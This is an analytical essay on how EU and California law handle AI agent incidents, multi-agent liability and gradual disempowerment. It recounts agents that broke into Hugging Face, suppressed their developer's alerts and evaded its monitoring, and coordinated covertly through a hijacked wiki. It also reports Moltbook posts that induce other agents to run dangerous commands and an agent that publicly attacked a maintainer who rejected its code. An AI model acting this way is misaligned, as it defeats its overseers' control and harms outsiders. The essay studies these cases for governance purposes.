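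The most unusual entry is "lawlessness". A model is lawless if it acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in its position would have, or for the legally protected interests of the people it affects. This definition avoids the difficult criminal law question of whether an AI system can have a guilty mind. OpenAI's agents would almost certainly count as lawless. But the Code only requires a company to consider lawlessness when it assesses its model. It does not forbid releasing a model with that tendency, and Hugging Face could not sue over it.

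The reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm and run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. A suspicion can count as awareness if it is reasonably likely to be right.

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A model's cyberattack exposes data, injures nobody and does little damage | No deadline | 5 days |
| A model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, but injures nobody | No deadline unless the damage exceeds $1 billion | 2 days |
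| Loss of control of a model kills someone | 15 days | 10 days |
| A model deceives its developer's monitoring, with no other harm | 15 days, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | No specific deadline |
| Agents misbehave but do no measurable harm | No deadline | No specific deadline |

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so an initial report under the Code would have been due by 25 July. Until an incident is resolved, the company must send updates at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must analyse the root cause, including what the model did and which safeguards failed.

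### Whether EU law reaches a test

The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and require a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

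The Commission did respond to the attack. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that it was in talks with the two companies by the end of July. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. On 9 October, its panel of independent scientists held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

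Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over their agents' hacks. The companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law.

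The Act may not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and nearly all the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that treating an escaped test agent as having been put into service would be "a bit of a stretch". An anonymous Commission official replied that the AI Office would not police testing itself, but could act if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both arguments and adds that the attack affected customers in the EU.

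Scannell's reading of the exemption is the better one. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory and does not easily cover an accidental escape.

The Commission's better argument, which neither side seems to have made publicly, is that some of the agents in the attack ran on a public model. About 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol running with reduced safeguards. The Code treats versions of a model with few or no safety measures as part of that model when a company assesses its risks. OpenAI would find it harder to call Sol pure research than the unreleased model, at least from the date it put Sol on the European market. The Code also commits signatories to managing risks during development, but it is only a guide to complying with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act to activities the Act exempts.

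California's SB 53 avoids this dispute because it rightly covers a frontier developer's use of its models, whether or not it has released them. However, its threshold for harm is too high. The EU set a sensible threshold, but its rules may not cover the right models.

### The German wiki

Another incident exposed a gap in both sets of rules. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and has since filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

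The agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, but the wiki was a public sign that OpenAI's agents were organising without permission. The Next Web points out that none of the EU's reporting deadlines clearly applies to such a case. SB 53 would require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The Commission would not reveal when OpenAI filed its report, so it is unclear whether the company met the Act's general duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

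The wiki also shows a weakness in any deadline that starts when a developer discovers a problem. A company that monitors its agents badly discovers fewer problems and so has fewer to report. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, social media and research papers, and to give outsiders a way to report them.

### One model or many

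SB 53 focuses on individual models. A catastrophic risk must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model", so the total harm from many small incidents may never reach the threshold. Suppose a shared flaw leads a thousand instances of one model to each cause $2 million in damage to a different company's systems in the same month. The total is $2 billion, but if the state counts a thousand separate incidents, none comes near the $1 billion damage threshold. A court might treat them as one incident because of the shared flaw, but the law does not settle this.

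The Code handles similar incidents better, since a company may combine several of them in one report. Under the Code, companies should also test models with tools and software like those customers will use, which could mean testing them in groups. But each company assesses only its own model, and nobody has to assess a market in which models from five companies trade with one another. The Code is also unclear about copies of the same model. A company might argue that a model cannot collude with itself, and most of the agents on OpenAI's message board were instances of one model.

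In the linen case, neither hotel chain's agent evaded control, broke a law or deceived anyone, so neither developer would have had to report anything under either set of rules.

### How wide a reporting duty should be

The first reason to keep reporting duties narrow is that broad ones would produce too many reports. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and depart from their instructions in one task out of 10,000. If every departure were reportable, the company would file 36,500 reports a year. Reviewing them at an hour each would occupy about 20 officials full-time, mostly with trivial cases, and the officials could easily miss the one alarming report about a message board. The EU already has too few people for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a small unit overseeing the most capable models and cites a recommendation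 that the AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Vague duties also create legal risk. Experts disagree about what loss of control means, so it would be harsh to fine a company for failing to recognise it within five days. A threshold of death or injury is at least clear. Reports could also describe unfixed security flaws, which is a good reason to keep the reports confidential, at least at first.

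These are good arguments against requiring a report whenever an agent disobeys, but they do not justify waiting until someone is hurt. An office could easily have read a report on each of the roughly 80 losses of control that California's lawyers say OpenAI has admitted. The Hugging Face attack was also the kind of event that most needs reporting, because it revealed a serious weakness before anyone died.

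A better rule would require prompt reports when agents cross boundaries that a company can recognise without working out what the agents intended. A developer could have five days to report that its agents had entered an outsider's systems without permission, or had disabled or evaded the developer's own monitoring. Smaller deviations could go into the summaries that SB 53 already requires every three months. The five-day requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack and the agents that suppressed OpenAI's alerts, and probably the alert of 27 June, depending on how the rule defined monitoring. It would still miss agents that stay within their permissions and do harm only in combination with someone else's agents.

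## Harm done by agents with different owners

OpenAI owned every agent that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody had to search for a defendant. When the agents belong to thousands of people who have never met, a victim may be unable to find the owners. Even a victim who finds them all may be unable to prove that any one of them caused the harm.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents posted and people watched, opened on 28 January 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people set up their own agents. Within days, agents seemed to have founded a religion about crustaceans, written manifestos against humanity and begun creating a private language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) notes that a cryptocurrency rose 1,800% on the premise that the machines were sentient.

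Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. The security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. Many registered agents were idle. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted 184,909 active ones.

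Li tried to estimate how many of the agents were acting autonomously. OpenClaw agents wake on a timer, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggested a timer, and a result above 1 suggested that a person repeatedly intervened. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced the origins of six phenomena that had made the site famous, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

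Timing is an imperfect clue, since a person can write a manifesto and have an agent post it on schedule. Li's measure of suspicious content, such as promotional language, showed no significant link with the timing measure. But the aftermath of the database leak gave the method some support. The leak forced the site offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to log their agents in again. The accounts with irregular timing came back first, as one would expect if people were actively running them.

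For a court, whether an agent acted alone matters less than whether anyone can connect it to an owner. Moltbook's records were poor evidence of that connection. Until Wiz's warnings led the site to close the leak, an outsider could use an agent's exposed key to post in its name, so a post did not prove that the listed owner was involved. Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) let each X account claim one agent, which is hard to reconcile with 88 agents per owner. Either the site did not enforce the rule or most agents had never been claimed.

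Even when an agent's owner is known, that person may be only partly responsible for what it does. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules, but these instructions can then spread from agent to agent and produce "outcomes that no single human directly controls". The researchers classed 18% of 228,684 posts as harmful, most of them as "manipulative", a category they admit may be too broad. A firmer figure is the 1.5% they classed as malicious, which included attempts to steal passwords or to get other agents to run dangerous commands. If an agent obeyed such a post and damaged a company's files, the company could blame the person behind the post, the owner of the agent that obeyed, or the site that displayed it.

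Attribution can fail even with one agent and one victim. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent searched his past contributions and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent stayed active while nobody claimed responsibility. The owner later came forward, but anonymously, and called the episode a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* adds that the owner had rotated the agent between several AI models, so one model developer's logs might not have shown everything the agent did.

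In March, Meta agreed to buy Moltbook. A Meta executive told staff that the Moltbook team had established a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*. Moltbook's January terms made agents responsible for what they posted and asked owners to monitor them, but its new terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do, Digital Today reported. Terms of service bind only the site and its users, so they don't settle what an owner owes to an outsider such as Shambaugh. That question could soon affect far more people, since Mark Zuckerberg said in October that Meta wanted to build a network of billions of its Muse agents working together, according to *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026).

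### One request each

Suppose a ticket-booking service fails if it receives more than 1,000 requests in one second. When a popular concert goes on sale, 1,500 agents, each with a different owner, send one request each in the same second. The service goes down for a day and loses $3 million.

Courts usually start with the "but-for" test, under which a defendant's act counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. If 1,500 agents with different owners each send one request and together overload a service, removing any one request leaves 1,499, and the service still fails. No single owner's agent therefore counts as a cause under the test, even though the agents caused the outage together.

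The test also gives odd results as the number of agents grows. If 1,001 agents had each sent one request, every owner would be a cause, since removing any one request would have saved the service, but with 1,002 agents no owner would be. Of the 1,500 requests actually sent, an owner would need to have sent at least 500 to count as a but-for cause.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, call this "diffuse causation". They distinguish it from cases where the records are incomplete, and from cases where the records are complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out. They describe an incident that seems to be of the last kind. In the AI Village, a public experiment, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude agent to look the list up, and the Claude agent created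 an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and each agent wasted more than eight hours on it while people kept telling them there was no list. Unlike the booking outage, this incident contained mistakes that somebody could have corrected, though one can argue about whether the invention or the empty file did more damage.

### What existing law does with the outage

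Lawyers have long known that the but-for test can fail. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, courts generally treat both as causes. But that rule applies to acts that were each enough to cause the harm, and a single request falls far short of that.

The UK Supreme Court considered a closer case in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), about insurance claims for business lost during the Covid-19 pandemic. *The law of causation* recounts that the judges borrowed an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but it would be absurd to say nobody was responsible. The court accepted that an event can count as a cause in combination with many similar ones. But it was interpreting insurance policies,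 and an insurer that has promised to cover a loss is in a very different position from 1,500 strangers.

American law has a similar idea. The American Law Institute's Restatements summarise US common law and influence judges without binding them. In an example from the third Restatement of torts, three people lean on a parked car and send it down a mountain, and all three count as causes even though any two would have been enough. Petrie-Flom Center (2022) notes that courts seldom use the broader theory of multiple sufficient causes, and that some people were urging the Institute to drop it.

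The first two Restatements also allowed courts to ask whether an act was a "substantial factor" in the harm. States now differ on which test to use. The highest court in Massachusetts has gone back to the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes, according to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2021). Under New Jersey's standard jury instruction, jurors still decide whether the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor "singly, or in combination with other causes", as Bloomberg Law's *Putting the 'but for' Back into Concurrent Causation* explains.

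Either approach could get the booking service past the but-for test, but each request is less than 0.07% of the traffic. New Jersey's instruction excludes trivial causes, and the third Restatement makes a similar exception. Every contribution to the service's $3 million loss would therefore be too small to create liability.

It would also have to show that the owners did something wrong. Sending one request to a public website is not careless, and an owner usually can't know how many other agents will do the same. Some owners might be at fault, such as those whose agents ignored a notice to wait. Suppose 400 owners were careless in this way and 1,100 were not. The 400 could reply that the other 1,100 requests would have brought the service down anyway. Sebok notes in *Damages* that the Institute's newer Restatement on remedies covers who pays when two wrongful causes coincide, but does not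 cover a wrongful cause that coincides with an innocent one.

Joint liability, by contrast, can make one owner pay far too much. When several people wrongfully cause a single harm, the victim can traditionally recover the whole loss from any of them, though many US states have restricted this. An owner with money could owe $3 million for one request and would then have to seek the other 1,499 owners' shares from them. People who act under a common plan can also be jointly liable, but these owners had no plan and did not know of one another.

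A court could instead divide the loss. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) discusses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that charges each party its average marginal contribution to the loss. If the requests arrived one at a time in random order, the 1,001st would crash the service, and each agent would have a 1 in 1,500 chance of having sent it. Each owner would therefore pay $3 million ÷ 1,500 = $2,000.

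The formula can charge an owner who sent many requests more than a proportional share of the loss. Suppose one owner sent 300 of the requests and 1,200 others sent one each. The large owner is still not a but-for cause, since the other 1,200 requests would have been enough to overload the service. If its 300 requests arrive as a block, they overload the service whenever between 701 and 1,000 of the others come first. That is 300 of the 1,201 possible positions, so the large owner pays about 25% of the loss, though it sent only 20% of the requests. This seems a sensible way to treat people who run fleets of agents. But it still requires a reason to hold the owners liable at all, and suing 1,200 people for under $2,000 each would probably cost more than it recovered.

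Market-share liability was designed for victims who cannot identify the culprit. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue several makers of DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy, without proving which company had made it. Each company's liability depended on its share of the market. If a court applied this rule to the outage, a developer whose model ran 60% of the agents would pay $1.8 million.

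Market-share liability fits these cases badly. Every maker of the drug DES sold essentially the same harmful product, but a model that sends a valid booking request may have nothing wrong with it. Agents that run on the same model also differ in their instructions and software, and an owner can switch models, as the owner of the agent MJ Rathbun did. Courts have also rarely extended the doctrine beyond DES.

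### The gaps nobody is in a position to close

Reid and colleagues classify the environments in which AI agents operate by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, or several organisations may agree on common rules, as firms do in a marketplace. In open environments, shared rules are not guaranteed, and an agent has no sure way to detect whether it is dealing with another agent. The researchers identify four gaps that no single company can fill. Two arise in open environments, where there is no common issuer of identities and no way to halt a cascade across platforms. The other two, unshared incidents and harms with no decisive contributor, already arise when one organisation controls every agent.

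| Gap | Why it persists | Effect on the booking outage |
|---|---|---|
| No one is entitled to issue and revoke identities for all agents | Technical standards exist, but no widely trusted issuer does | The service may be unable to find owners who host their own agents |
| No operator can halt a cascade across platforms | Operators have no forum for acting together, and one that ordered a halt might be liable for the interruption | The service can block its own traffic, but the agents may move on and crash a rival |
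| Companies rarely share incidents | They fear for their reputations, and public databases mostly record harms that became public | Another service may have had a near miss last week without warning anyone |
| Some harms have no decisive contributor | The harm comes from many individually reasonable acts | No owner is a but-for cause |

The identity gap may be the easiest to narrow. Reid and colleagues compare it with the problem of securing websites, which Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing free certificates automatically. Payment networks have also begun to narrow the gap. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets the merchant and the banks recognise when an agent has made a purchase. Revoking an identity is harder, because no central provider is in contact with everyone who might rely on it. Credentials that expire quickly partly solve this, but they work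 poorly for agents that run for months.

Reid and colleagues mostly analyze harms that could happen rather than ones that have. They acknowledge that some of the most worrying possibilities, such as agents taking over the registries and reputation systems they depend on, have not been observed at scale. They leave it to lawyers and regulators to decide what new rules the gaps require.

### Identifiers and records

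A registry like the one Meta described would give the booking service 1,500 names. It would help most if the 1,500 agents had far fewer owners. At Moltbook's average of 88 agents per owner, they would have about 17, few enough to sue. If one person controlled 500 or more of the agents, that person would be a but-for cause of the harm. Reid and colleagues want identity systems to show when many agents have the same principal, since someone could otherwise create many fake identities.

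Records would also identify an agent that had retried many times a second. Shambaugh faced one agent with one owner, so the owner's name would have solved most of the attribution problem. But if 1,500 separate owners each sent one reasonable request, perfect records would only confirm that each owner's request was reasonable.

Identification also has drawbacks. To stop people from inventing owners, Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person to one basic credential, but concede that this is hard to do on a large scale. Identification would also make it harder to run an agent anonymously, including for people with good reasons to do so.

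### Duties on platforms and software makers

A more promising approach is to look for a choice made by someone other than the owners. To do this, *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that a court examine how an AI system pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence of people's intent, foresight and care. The court would then graph how people, organisations and AI systems influenced one another, and use the graph to divide blame among developers, deployers and users without making the AI system a legal person.

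For the outage, the graph would at first show 1,500 thin lines running from the owners to the crash. But suppose all the agents used the same software, and its default setting made them book at exactly the same second. A random delay of up to ten seconds would have spread the requests to about 150 a second, well below the limit. The default setting would then be a but-for cause of the crash, traceable to a single developer. If the agents used different software and the timing was a coincidence, the graph would show no such person. Mukherjee and Chang's method helps courts trace fault through a complicated system only when someone was at fault.

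If the agents had all booked through one platform, the platform could have queued their requests. If the law required it to do so, the service could sue one defendant, and the court would face a simple question of whether the platform had a working limit. Evidence from Moltbook suggests that such limits work. 10a Labs found spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, and that their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the agents largely ignored softer guidance but changed their behaviour overnight when the site imposed hard constraints.

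The duty would work like the broker checks introduced after the flash crash, and like them it would cover only traffic that passes through a gatekeeper. It would miss agents that reach the service over the open web. The service could protect itself by refusing the 1,001st request, which is the simplest fix, and a court might ask why it hadn't. Public institutions often don't have that option. A benefits office that must consider every valid appeal, for example, cannot turn one away because a thousand others arrived the same morning.

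### Treating the agents like a company

Company law already deals with harm that many people produce together, since a victim can sue the company without working out which employee did what. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that AI agents can form groups with aims of their own, much as people form corporations. They warn of a "problem of many hands", in which it becomes hard to hold anyone accountable. Their main remedy is a market design in which agents would trade in a closed environment and reach outside systems only through approved gateways. Monitoring and regulation would add further layers of defence.

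Such a gateway would have prevented the outage by holding back some of the requests, but it would also have ended the open setting in which the problem arose. Suing the group as if it were a company would work less well. A company has a registered address, assets and directors who can change what it does, while the 1,500 agents had no common aim and stopped interacting a second later. The idea better suits an organised group such as the agents on OpenAI's message board, which divided up work and had a coordinator, though those agents were already run by a company.

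The useful part of the comparison is the shared compensation fund. If a million owners each paid in $3 a year, the fund could cover one $3 million outage annually, and the affected service would not have to prove who caused it. Some countries compensate people injured in road accidents in a similar way. But a flat fee gives owners no reason to run agents more carefully, so the fund would need to charge more for large fleets or for agents without rate limits. It would also need a registry to collect from, and nobody issues the identities that a registry would depend on.

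### Making the agent a legal person

The most radical proposal is to make the agent itself legally responsible. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person that people in this debate often confuse. The law creates some persons, such as companies, mainly to organise people's rights and liabilities. It only recognises human beings as persons, which is called legal identity. Every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter currently treats AI systems as objects. Alexander and colleagues argue that treating them this way may eventually make the law incoherent for some advanced systems that act much as people do, though they think today's disputes may be manageable without a change.

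Either kind of personhood would not help the booking service much. It would have 1,500 new defendants, but none of them was a but-for cause of the harm. It would also have to decide what counts as one agent, which isn't obvious for instances of a single model or for an agent that changes models from week to week.

The main objection to personhood is that it would let people escape responsibility. Suppose each agent is a legal person with limited liability and $50 in its account. Even if a court held all 1,500 liable, the service would recover at most $75,000 of its $3 million, and the owners would keep any money they had kept out of the accounts. In a Roman precedent described by Mukherjee and Chang, slaves had no legal personality but could do business with a fund called the *peculium*. The master's liability for those dealings could be limited to the value of the fund, but a master who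 had ordered the transaction was liable in full. Idaho and Utah have avoided the issue by forbidding AI personhood.

A legislature could meet part of the objection by requiring each agent to carry insurance and by keeping owners liable for what they ordered or failed to prevent. But both measures would work even if the agent were not a legal person.

The argument for personhood is strongest when an agent has no owner left, perhaps because the owner has died or deliberately set it up to run alone. But courts can already take control of property whose owner is unknown, as Alexander and colleagues explain, citing *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. They can do this without treating the property as responsible for anything. A court could seize an ownerless agent's money and order its hosting company to switch it off on much the same basis, if someone could find out where it was running.

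## The argument that institutions will stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human work and judgement, the economy, the state and culture could slowly stop responding to people, without any AI system breaking a rule or seizing power. People might never notice this loss of control, whereas somebody eventually notices when AI agents attack a company or crash a service. The paper also argues that the loss could become irreversible and end in catastrophe.

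This is the broadest claim about loss of control and the hardest to test, because its early stages would look like ordinary progress. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could remain numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered, but only if they had lost meaningful influence over where society is going and had no realistic way to get it back. Chin and colleagues add that humanity has no central authority and no deliberately designed control loop. At that scale, people would lose control through many local decisions to delegate, most of them sensible.

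### Earlier stories about automated firms

The argument builds on earlier work by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sorted the ways AI could harm whole societies by who is accountable. Their decision tree has six outcomes:

- no single group is primarily accountable for creating the technology;
- its creators did not expect it to affect society much;
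- they expected a large effect but not a harmful one;
- they expected harm and accepted it as a side effect of seeking profit or influence;
- criminals or other private groups meant to cause harm;
- a state used the technology in war or law enforcement.

Critch and Russell call the first outcome "diffusion of responsibility". They apply the phrase to those who built and deployed the technology, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues used it for agents that leave a problem to their teammates. Critch and Russell's real-world example is the flash crash of 2010. They point out that people could repair the damage, which may not always be possible with more powerful systems.

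Their fictional example is the Production Web. Companies adopt software to help managers, and it turns out to manage staff well enough to replace the managers. Competitors have to follow. Eventually automated firms in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need. Their boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or "merely appeasing" them, and by then people rely on the firms too heavily to shut them down. The firms then use up farmland and drinking water.

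In this argument, firms face two competitive pressures to automate. Automated firms work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated firms. Suppose a contract takes ten rounds of offers. If both firms' agents answer within a minute, they finish in about 20 minutes. If a manager at one firm takes a day to approve each reply, the contract takes ten days. The slower firm loses business even if its managers make better decisions.

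Critch's earlier essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), gives three versions of the story. In one, managers lose their jobs first, in another engineers do, and in a third the banks and regulators try to keep up. All three end the same way because competition to produce more drives events in the same direction, whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if different people take the lead or someone briefly wanders off. Aligning or shutting down one AI system might therefore do little to change the outcome.

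The essay also describes a problem for American antitrust law, which relies heavily on whether conduct harms consumers. The automated firms sell excellent goods at very low prices, so a lawyer would find it very hard to show harm until it was too late to do much about it.

One objection is that the firms in these stories are misaligned, because their real objectives are opaque patterns learned from successful businesses. The stories may therefore only show what badly designed AI would do. An AI chief executive that served its shareholders would surely warn them that the company was destroying their drinking water. This objection weakens the stories' ending more than their middle, because people can lose track of what a company is doing even when its AI obeys them. A board could tell its AI chief executive to stop consulting it on most decisions, because rival boards had done so and were winning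 contracts. The board would then know less each month about what the company was doing.

Kulveit and colleagues also rely on competitive pressure, but their argument does not require a closed circle of firms. They extend it to governments and culture, and they try to explain why institutions serve people at all. Their argument can be broken into five premises, some of which have much more evidence than others.

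| Premise | What people have observed | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | States that live on oil income are often less democratic, though researchers dispute the cause | Institutions that need hardly anyone will stop serving people |
| AI can supply much of what people contribute | AI writes most of the code at a leading AI company | AI can do most work, including work whose quality is hard to check |
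| Competition rewards those who replace people | Some automation of decisions raises profits | Organisations that keep people in charge cannot survive |
| Changes in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another | Wealth already influences politics and the media | The reinforcement is stronger than the resistance it provokes |
| Law cannot easily reverse the process | Rules for AI often miss new kinds of harm | Lawmakers and courts lose the practical ability to correct this |

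### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions on their side both explicitly, through actions such as voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, by being needed. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. An employer has to offer terms that people will accept. Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey. In August 1991, officers of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this implicit influence because no society has ever been without it.

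States that live on oil are the closest thing to a test of this argument, because they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in 2001 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that oil did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil income that foreign companies had controlled.

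If Andersen and Ross are right, the key factor is whether the government gets its money without it passing through citizens. A state that lived on taxes from a few automated companies would be in roughly that position. Norway, the standard counterexample, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income if they are in place before it arrives. Oil states are an imperfect comparison, because even the richest of them still needs people as soldiers, officials and doctors.

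The best objection to the premise is that many rights don't depend on the holder being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, and governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. A shareholder receives dividends without doing anything for the company. If people keep their votes and their property, they could in principle live very well in an economy that doesn't need their labour.

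Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property rights protect people only if institutions enforce them. That is true, but it doesn't show that the institutions would stop enforcing them. Pensioners are also not a clean test of what happens to a whole population that nobody needs, because they live in a society run by people who expect to grow old. Ownership is also a weak safeguard because the richest tenth of households in the United States hold the large majority of shares. If those households controlled everything, society would be very unequal, but humanity would not have lost control. The two outcomes are easy to confuse, and they call for different remedies.

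### What AI can supply

The clearest figure for 2026 comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). This is a big change for a major company, but it is also close to the most favourable case for automation, because Anthropic makes the model, its staff know how to use it, and programmers can check much of the code by running it. The figure also covers only writing the code, not deciding what to build.

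Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Much of what people do in institutions is closer to that research than to writing code. For example, a judge who weighs two children's interests in a custody case cannot run a test to check whether the decision was right.

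Still, this objection won't hold for long if the models keep improving, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect them to improve quickly. Hard-to-check work may also be less of a barrier than it seems, because an organisation that can't tell a good decision from a mediocre one may well choose the cheaper source of decisions.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents, so full replacement is probably not the next stage. Some people would gain influence during that stage. An official who handles ten times as many cases with an assistant is harder to replace than before, but nine colleagues no longer have work to do.

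AI cannot vote unless the law changes, so a government that no longer relied on its citizens' work, taxes or obedience would still have to win their votes. It is unclear how much an elected government could do if it had to rely on AI systems, and on the few companies running them, to carry out its decisions.

### What competition rewards

There is some evidence from real markets that businesses can profit from handing decisions to software. German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, for example, had higher margins. The extra profit came from drivers, which is a reason to doubt that whatever succeeds in a market is good for people.

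But a reward for automating some decisions is much weaker than the pressure in the Production Web, where firms that keep human workers disappear. How far competition would go depends on how much keeping people in charge slows a firm's growth. Suppose two equally large groups of firms reinvest their profits. The fully automated firms grow by 10% a year, and the others, which let people make the main decisions, grow by 9%. After 30 years the second group still has about 43% of their combined size. If human decisions cut its growth to 5%, it has about 20%. Customers or governments would have room to favour the human-run firms if the gap in growth were one percentage point, but doing so would be expensive if it were five. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

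Kapoor and colleagues make the strongest case for expecting slow change. They accept that AI will transform society but think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but the drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Regulation, professional norms and inertia slow change in other fields too.

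This is a good argument against predictions of sudden change, but *Gradual Disempowerment* makes no such prediction. A process that takes 40 years could still end badly. The delay does give people time to respond, and Kapoor and colleagues want to use that time to reform institutions, which they regard as an important source of stability.

Reforms that speed up an institution may or may not reduce people's influence over it. A clinical trial, for example, is slow partly because of duplicated paperwork and partly because patients, doctors and regulators each have a chance to refuse. Removing the duplicated paperwork would not reduce anyone's influence, but replacing the regulator's judgement with a model's would, even if the model approved better drugs. Both changes could make trials faster, so a reformer who measures only speed would not be able to distinguish them.

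### How one change leads to another

Economic, political and cultural changes could each make the others harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from automation gain the means to influence regulation, and looser regulation lets them automate more. A government that collects most of its revenue from these companies has less reason to restrain them. As AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and more people form attachments to them, the public may come to see these changes as normal or desirable.

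Whether such a loop keeps growing depends on its strength. Let g be the amount of further automation that each unit of automation causes through politics and culture. The total effect of one initial unit is then 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1. The loop doubles the initial change before levelling off if g is 0.5, and multiplies it by five if g is 0.8. If g is 1 or more, the change keeps growing until something else limits it. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think g is positive, which is fairly plausible, but they don't show that it is anywhere near 1.

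The most detailed reply so far is *Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also produce feedback in the other direction, because people who lose jobs or status organise and fight back. If resistance lowers g in the sum above from 0.8 to 0.5, the total effect falls from five times the initial change to two times.

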